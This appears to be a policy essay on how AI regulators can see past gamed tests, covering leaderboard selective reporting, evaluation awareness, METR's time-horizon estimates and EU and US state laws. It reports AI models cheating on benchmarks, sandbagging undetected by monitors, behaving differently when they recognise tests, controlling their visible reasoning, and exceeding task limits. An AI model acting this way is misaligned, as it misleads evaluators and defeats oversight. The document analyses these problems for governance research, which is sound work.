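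Road testing was a behavioural method, and it worked because researchers could measure the harm where it occurred and because the software relied on a short list of cues that ordinary driving did not reproduce. An AI regulator has a harder job. Anyone can buy a car and drive it, but other people's conversations with an AI system are private, and a language model can use any detail of its input as a cue.

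### What developers have done and what they might do

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million comparisons and found that the organisers had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. The organisers also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

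Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if every score was measured honestly. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that releases a version that really is better has done nothing wrong, but that version's score needs to be measured again.

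Evidence that companies train models towards the leaderboard is less direct. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data. This establishes that training on the data would improve results and that some companies had plenty of it, but not that any of them trained on it to raise their scores. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, though the evidence of private testing does not depend on their interpretation.

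Restructuring to avoid regulatory thresholds has mostly been predicted rather than observed. A developer could keep a training run just below a compute limit, shift computation from training to use, or divide a project between companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* predicts that a tax on electricity or water might lead companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction or move computation abroad. Burnat and Davidson's finding that a vendor provides only the minimum auditability is also theoretical.

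The closest documented case concerns chips. In 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast they could exchange data. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the restricted version. This was legal until the government changed the rule in 2023. An AI developer could likewise stay below a compute threshold without deceiving anyone.

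### How often models recognise a test

Language models can detect a test without special code like that written by Volkswagen's engineers. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. It seemed to judge mostly by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Because the researchers asked the question, the result measures the model's ability to recognize tests, not how often it considers whether it is being tested during one.

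How often models themselves raise the possibility that they are being tested varies widely. Williams and colleagues studied two groups of alignment tests, which look for conduct such as deception or cheating. They found explicit statements of test awareness in 1.2% of GPT-5.2's samples in one group and 26.8% in the other, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) studied how models respond to hints about a preferred answer, and found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

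Awareness of being tested was much more common when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Anthropic had made a similar judgment about an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the company says it withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model had so often identified them as tests.

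Evaluation awareness can increase during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of explicit statements of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes versions from each stage of training. The rate was about the same after each of the first two stages of further training and substantially higher after reinforcement learning.

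An outside examiner may miss some of these statements because companies often give users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original. In one experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness in 5.1% of the original reasoning but 2.6% of the summaries.

A model may also represent a test internally without mentioning it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and in under 1% of real conversations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by applying a probe to the activations of each of the six open models they studied, although at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness of a test. However,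 the probe's score had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned a test. Test questions also differ in style from ordinary conversation, so such a probe may partly detect style.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Test results could mislead a regulator if models misbehave less when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests, below a safety limit of 10%. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of comparable cases in use. The 20 points are an assumption, and an evaluator cannot work out the true figure from the average test score. The evaluator has to compare the model's behaviour in a setting that looks like a test with its behaviour in one that looks like ordinary use.

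Apollo Research and OpenAI provided the most direct experimental evidence. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and less common when they added such reasoning.

Anthropic's results are milder. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that suppressing the model's internal representation of a test modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful requests. The effect on other tests was limited. Anthropic said this could mean that the model is less safe in use than in tests, or that assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported signs of test awareness with only modest effects on behaviour.

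Feng and colleagues show why these experiments are hard to interpret. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, they found the neurons whose activity differed most when the model was writing about being tested, and held 5,000 of them at their usual values. Across the models and tests in the study, this cut the rate at which models mentioned being tested from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals fell even in answers that did not mention a test, and the drop in mentions explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. When the team preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned. The intervention had therefore weakened refusal directly, so a fall in refusals after such an experiment does not prove that the model had been behaving well because of the test.

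Comparisons without any intervention are mixed too. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but awareness did not systematically influence outcomes. In one episode, the model considered that refusing might be the correct answer, but guessed that the test required it to pour a liquid, and poured it. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%, so stated awareness does not account for the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

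Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that a model might take harmful actions because it believes nothing in the environment is real. The UK AI Security Institute could not rule this out when Astra attacked simulated software projects outside the limits of its task. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits, so a regulator cannot dismiss an attack just because the model thought it was harmless.

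The evidence on sandbagging mainly concerns whether models can do it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, Astra could do so undetected, even by monitors built to catch sandbagging. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's actions alone may not show whether it is performing poorly on purpose, which was also the difficulty in the sandbagging game. Reading the model's written reasoning might help, but Astra has more control over its reasoning than earlier models had. When instructed to change the form or content of its reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of reasoning passages of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't establish that Astra underperforms without being asked to.

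### One model with three time horizons

A model can also respond to a test by cheating. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident, reported by Anthropic in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answers and used them. When METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that the result depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating.

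METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the method fits a curve relating the probability of success to task length. In its test of Sol, METR (2026) counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy that the task did not allow. It obtained three estimates:

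| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The estimates differ so much partly because the test has few long tasks. After expanding its collection in January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. In a simplified version of the calculation with just two task lengths, suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. If the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time task length doubles, success reaches 50% at about 12 hours. Now suppose the evaluator accepts some disputed attempts, which raises success on the 16-hour tasks to 70% without any change in the model's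 behaviour. Success then falls much more slowly as tasks get longer, and reaches 50% only at about 141 hours.

METR does not consider any of the three figures for Sol robust. By the standard method, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest estimate would put Sol far ahead of both, but that estimate is well beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

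If a law imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be exempt under the first scoring rule and covered under the other two. Even the confidence interval for the standard estimate spans the threshold. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two competent evaluators could reach different legal results.

How the regulator scores cheating would also affect what developers do. If cheating counts as failure, it lowers the model's measured time horizon, so a developer near the threshold has a reason not to remove it. If cheating counts as success, a developer may get the model below the threshold by removing it, but the regulator is then partly measuring skill at breaking the test. Excluding attempts that involve cheating discards several of the long tasks that were most informative.

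A regulator could apply the duties whenever any reasonable scoring rule puts the model over the threshold. Cheating would no longer help a developer escape the duties, although some models with modest abilities would face unnecessary requirements. Alternatively, the law could make an unstable estimate grounds for closer examination.

METR did not rely on the time horizon. It concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

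### Which remedies work from outside

Regulators have several possible replies to gaming, and they differ in how much information they need from the company.

| Reply | Effect on developers' gaming | Effect on models that recognise tests | Information from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests | Strong for released systems | Small unless the test resembles real use | None |
| Monitoring in real use | Strong | Strong for harm that monitors can recognise | Usage logs |
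| Incident reports | Weak without checks | Limited to incidents that someone notices | Records to check the reports |
| Randomised audits | Strong with full records | Indirect | Test and training records |
| Penalties for misreporting | Strong if detection is likely | Indirect | Proof of what the company knew |

A regulator could test a model unannounced through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results with those the developer submitted. This would expose a special version prepared for the test, and fresh questions would reduce the benefit of training on old ones. Testing through customer accounts cannot cover a model that the developer has not released or uses only internally, and a model may still recognise the test from its content.

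More realistic tests make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested, but they can raise or lower measured risk. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage almost to zero. Some earlier tests may have provoked the behaviour they were meant to detect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that not all suspicion makes a test invalid. An unusual task that makes a model suspicious during a test would probably do the same in real use. Suspicion caused by an artificial environment is a greater problem because it would be absent in real use.

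Monitoring models in real use is the most direct way to make observed behaviour a reliable proxy again, because it measures behaviour where the harm would occur. Williams and colleagues approximate this before release by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.2, the rates of test awareness in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time.

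Across all 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. It underestimated one type of misbehaviour by a factor of 21. Like any random sample, a simulation would probably miss very rare catastrophes.

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this method on public conversations. With conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used OpenAI's recent private data. A regulator could get much of the benefit of the private data by having the company run the simulation under supervision. Both versions work without access to the model's weights, but someone still has to judge the answers correctly.

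Incident reports extend monitoring to harm that no test anticipated. But if regulators reward companies for reporting few incidents, the number of reports becomes another proxy, which a company can lower by looking less carefully. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents involving Sol. It would worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders cannot settle this with conventional tests before release, because that requires deep access to internal systems. Reports from customers and victims provide an independent check, but only on harm that reaches them.

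Randomised audits can reveal selective reporting if the auditor can see every test the developer ran. Suppose a developer ran 200 tests and left ten bad results out of its report. An auditor who checks 20 of the tests at random has about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If the developer never recorded those tests, the auditor needs another source, such as computing logs. For public leaderboards, Singh, Nan and colleagues propose the simpler rule that organisers publish every score and allow no retractions.

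The less likely regulators are to detect a hidden result, the larger the penalty for hiding it must be. If hiding a bad result is worth $50 million to a company, regulators audit one company in ten, and an audit finds half of what companies hide, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to make hiding the result unprofitable. Auditing every company would lower that figure to $100 million. The penalty should be for misreporting and not for the bad result itself, or companies will have a reason to avoid testing. Companies should also be required to test, because a company that never looks for a problem has nothing to misreport.

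## What current laws let regulators see

A regulator needs legal authority to audit test records or fine a company for hiding a bad result. Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide which developers have duties, and they rely on documents written by the developers to learn how risky the models are. Of the main European and American laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), only the EU's AI Act gives a public authority the right to examine a model.

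### Which developers must disclose what

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it write a general safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model they put on the market.

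Three American states use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times as high. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contain nearly identical definitions, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows them closely. Exceeding the compute threshold alone brings fairly light duties. The developer must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

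The heavier duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. A start-up with an equally capable model and revenue of $400 million would not have these duties, although revenue has no obvious connection to what a model can do.

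| Law | Main trigger | What the developer must hand over | Who has a right to examine the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Documents on request and reports of serious incidents | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use | Nobody |
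| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | A private auditor, as far as the audit reasonably requires |

The states define a reportable incident narrowly. It must involve death or injury, damage of more than $1 billion, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If AI agents broke into another company and did $100 million of damage without hurting anyone or deceiving their developer, the developer would not have to report it. Regulators will therefore not hear about many near misses that they could use to learn about rare disasters.

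### Who may open the model

SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

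Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, such an evaluation could include access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators can also inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and they can have at least the same access as the company's own employees. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a simple test of outputs would not justify a demand for weights.

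The Commission can also make the company switch off any logs of what the evaluators do, which keeps the evaluators' questions out of the training data for the company's next model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the law. Its enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

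Fines in the EU can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut these figures from $10 million and $30 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the company in the earlier example, which gained $50 million by hiding a bad result, even if it were certain to be caught.

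New York also gave up some of the information it had planned to collect. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an earlier version of the law that gave the attorney general access to a developer's unredacted safety protocol and required developers to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The amended law contains neither requirement, though the office in charge can add reporting duties later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026.

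Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the audit concerns compliance with the law, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a framework that set its danger thresholds too high. The state receives a redacted copy of the report, and DLA Piper (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version.

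The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, though it cannot make payment depend on the result. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.

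On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, so it gives regulators no new right to see anything.

### Systems that stay inside the company

When a company releases a model, users complain about its faults, researchers test it and competitors look for weaknesses. A system that the company uses only internally produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that regulators learn only what the company discloses about such a system. Internal systems may also be more dangerous than public ones, because companies often use versions that comply with any request and may let them read private code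 or start training runs.

Compute is the only usual proxy that remains partly visible to regulators. Outputs and test scores stay on the company's computers, so even a black-box test requires the company's consent or a legal power. Outside testing therefore loses one of its main practical advantages over inspection.

Internal systems can also change without the clear breaks that a public release provides. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it does not have to make a new disclosure between its regular reports.

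The American state laws cover internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. The state does not receive the underlying test results and has no independent way to check the summary. Developers must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally, but none of the laws defines that word.

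How much EU regulators learn about internal models depends on an untested reading of the AI Act. Kwon and Casper argue that most internal models count as on the market once a company builds them into a working system. They still expect regulators to receive only the general safety framework for these models, because the detailed report is due when a company puts a model on the market. But if their reading is right, the Act would seem to require the detailed report too.

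A regulator with the power to demand weights still has to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper find a circular problem in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress. The government could request code, training data and weights from developers of advanced systems, but for an internal system, it might need that information to learn that the developer had built an advanced system. New York avoids part of the problem by requiring large developers to register, though the register will not identify the systems they use internally.

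Regulators in other industries have solved this by putting inspectors on site, as the American nuclear regulator does. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it. Such evaluators could see internal systems that customers never use. But without a law requiring this access, each company would decide how much to give and could withdraw it.

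### What behavioural tests cannot certify

A stronger case for inspection is that governments want assurances that no outside test can provide. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reach this conclusion in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, which compares 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that independent evaluators usually get. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias or to show that a model has some capability. But they argue that these tests cannot show that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, because a model that hides one throughout a test produces the same results as a model without one.

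They call the difference between the access a claim requires and the access evaluators have the "audit gap". They put SB 53 in their worst category, which seems harsh, because the law requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, summarise the results and avoid materially false statements, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. The danger is that the public or a government will mistake a report that meets these requirements for proof of safety. In the EU, the July 2026 rules have narrowed the legal part of the gap, since experts appointed by the Commission can now get the weights.

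As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot scheme in which a developer backs up a specific claim about its model with evidence from the internals. The developer would provide

- a probe that recognises from the activations when a prompt calls for the behaviour in question
- an experiment showing that the behaviour weakens when someone disables particular components
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training and was not there before.

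An independent verifier would repeat all of this in a secure enclave, protected hardware that keeps the weights sealed while the tests run. Someone other than the developer would set the minimum scores beforehand, such as an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe. The verifier would work within a fixed computing limit, such as one day on a single H100 chip, and would publish the result even if the evidence failed. The goal for 2028 is to let developers include a certificate from such a 72-hour audit in their AI Act submissions.

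Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small experiments of the second type are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models with more than 405 billion, secure enclaves cannot yet run the full set of tests at a reasonable cost. Developers may also refuse to share the version of a model from before safety training.

A more basic problem is that the example claim, that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons, is about outputs, so an ordinary black-box test could check it on the same prompts. The pilot accepts only claims that the verifier can test on a set of examples, and the absence of a hidden objective is hard to put in that form. The minimum AUROC for the probe is also less demanding than it looks, because a probe can exceed it and still miss most cases when false alarms have to be rare, as the probe for falsification by AI agents did.

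Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone, or if their three kinds of internal evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at separating aligned models from sophisticated deceptive ones. The auditing games have begun to test this, and the results vary greatly between models and tools.

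### Who would act on evidence from the internals

Suppose an inspector's probe for deception gives high readings whenever an AI system works on safety research, but nobody has seen the system do anything wrong. Some alignment researchers argue that these readings would probably not persuade a company to withdraw the system or a government to ban it, even if the probe had strong scientific support. Such decisions are very expensive, and most of the people who make them cannot judge whether the probe is reliable. They would want to see the system do something harmful that they could understand.

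If so, access to the internals is most useful for finding inputs that make a system misbehave. In *AuditBench*, for example, features picked out by one white-box tool helped the investigator find questions that would expose a hidden bias. Access can also help explain misbehaviour already observed, for example by indicating whether an AI system undermined an experiment deliberately or by mistake.

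Legal procedure also favours evidence that people can understand. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally examine the file. They could readily challenge evidence from a probe by pointing to its false alarms. A record of the model sabotaging a task would be harder to dismiss, although they might still argue that the test was unrealistic.

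People sometimes act on internal signals alone. Doctors may treat a patient who has no symptoms after an abnormal recording of brain activity, because similar recordings have been reliable warnings in the past. People could come to trust a probe in the same way if high readings repeatedly came before visible misbehaviour. Regulators also make many decisions that need less proof than a ban, and a high reading might justify another month of testing or a smaller release.

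The argument is about what will persuade people, which may differ from what is true. If a model recognised every test and behaved well in all of them, inspectors would have no misbehaviour to show. Evidence from the model's internals might then be the only warning, and it might not be enough to make anyone act.

### What inspection costs

Illinois lets a developer protect its trade secrets by requiring auditors to work on its premises and barring them from taking notes or copies. These restrictions also make it hard for anyone else to check the auditor's work. Developers can also redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

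The security of the weights is a more serious concern. A thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards, so every extra person or computer with access adds some risk. The EU requires its experts to maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss those who fail to protect confidential information. However, the Commission's power to switch off logging creates a dilemma, because the logs that would let a company see the evaluators' questions might also be the ones it would use to tell whether somebody had copied the weights. A secure enclave helps, as does having the developer run the analysis under supervision.

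Qualified inspectors are also scarce. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 delayed its annual audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement. In the EU, the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the expert's independence, but many experienced evaluators learned their skills by working with developers.

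### A warning from banking

Regulators who get inside information can still be misled, as happened with the rules on bank capital. Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Older international rules set the required amount by broad categories of borrower. The Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, effectively replaced this crude proxy with inside information by letting banks use their own statistical models of each borrower's risk once supervisors had examined and approved the models.

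*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, found that the German banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For 1,000 loans with an estimated default rate of 1%, that would mean 15 to 20 defaults instead of 10. Loans made under the new approach had lower official risk than loans made under the old one, but borrowers defaulted on them more often. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

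Other studies link the errors to banks' incentives. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found that among banks that had lent to the same borrower, those with less capital reported lower risks. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that a bank's trading losses exceeded its own risk estimates more often after its capital fell, which is when regulators most need accurate estimates.

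The researchers could discover this because borrowers default fairly often and banks record the defaults. An AI regulator can seldom compare a probe's readings with actual catastrophes, so a misleading probe might stay in use much longer. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce the right internal evidence without making it safer. In their pilot, the developer supplies the code and the verifier reruns it. Rerunning the code would expose false results but might not expose a probe that measured the wrong thing. An inspector with direct access to the weights could build a different probe and keep it secret from the developer, which the EU's rules appear to allow.

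### Rules on outcomes and rules on management

Regulators need not choose the same approach for every company that works with AI. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer proposed a way of choosing in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A government can set rules on outcomes, such as a limit on pollution. It can require a particular technology, such as a filter. Or it can regulate management, by making each firm study its own risks and write a plan to control them. The best choice depends on whether the government can assess the firms' outputs and on how alike the firms are:

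| | Firms are alike | Firms differ |
|---|---|---|
| Government can assess outputs | Rules on outcomes or technology | Rules on outcomes |
| Government cannot easily assess outputs | Rules on technology | Rules on management |

Food safety rules are one example of rules on management. Inspectors cannot test every piece of meat for bacteria, and food factories vary too much for a single technical standard. Governments therefore require each factory to work out where contamination could occur and plan how to prevent it. Factory managers know their processes better than the inspectors do, but they may have reasons to write a weak plan or ignore a good one. The inspectors must therefore be able to tell whether the plan is adequate and whether the factory follows it.

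Frontier developers are in a similar position on hidden objectives and rare catastrophes, because a government cannot reliably assess these risks from outputs. Nobody has a safeguard that is known to work against hidden objectives, and a law that required today's best attempt could discourage developers from finding a better one. This makes it hard to require a specific technology, though such a rule might otherwise suit developers that are few and use broadly similar methods. Rules on management are the natural choice, and the American state laws take this approach by requiring each large developer to write and follow its own framework.

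Under this approach, regulators still have to judge the plans. An auditor in Illinois can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but may not be able to tell whether those tests would catch a dangerous model. Inspecting the model is one way to find out. For harms that appear in outputs, such as biased answers or help with cyberattacks, a government could set rules on outcomes for the same developers and rely largely on outside tests.

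Thousands of other firms build products on frontier models, and they differ much more from one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not treat firms as frontier developers if they only use other companies' models or build applications on them. These products' results are often easy to assess. A regulator can compare a hiring tool's decisions for different groups, or count a medical assistant's mistakes, without knowing anything about the weights. In such cases, Coglianese and Lazer's framework favours rules on outcomes. Rules on management may work better when harm takes years to appear, as it might if a tutoring system slows children's progress.

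Most firms that build products on another company's AI model could not inspect the model even if a regulator told them to, because they use it through the developer's interface. A hidden fault in one model could also appear in thousands of products at once. Penalties for bad results would give each firm a reason to test its own product and demand better information from the developer. But the firms still could not find a fault that shows only in the weights, so the developer or someone with the right to inspect its model has to find it.
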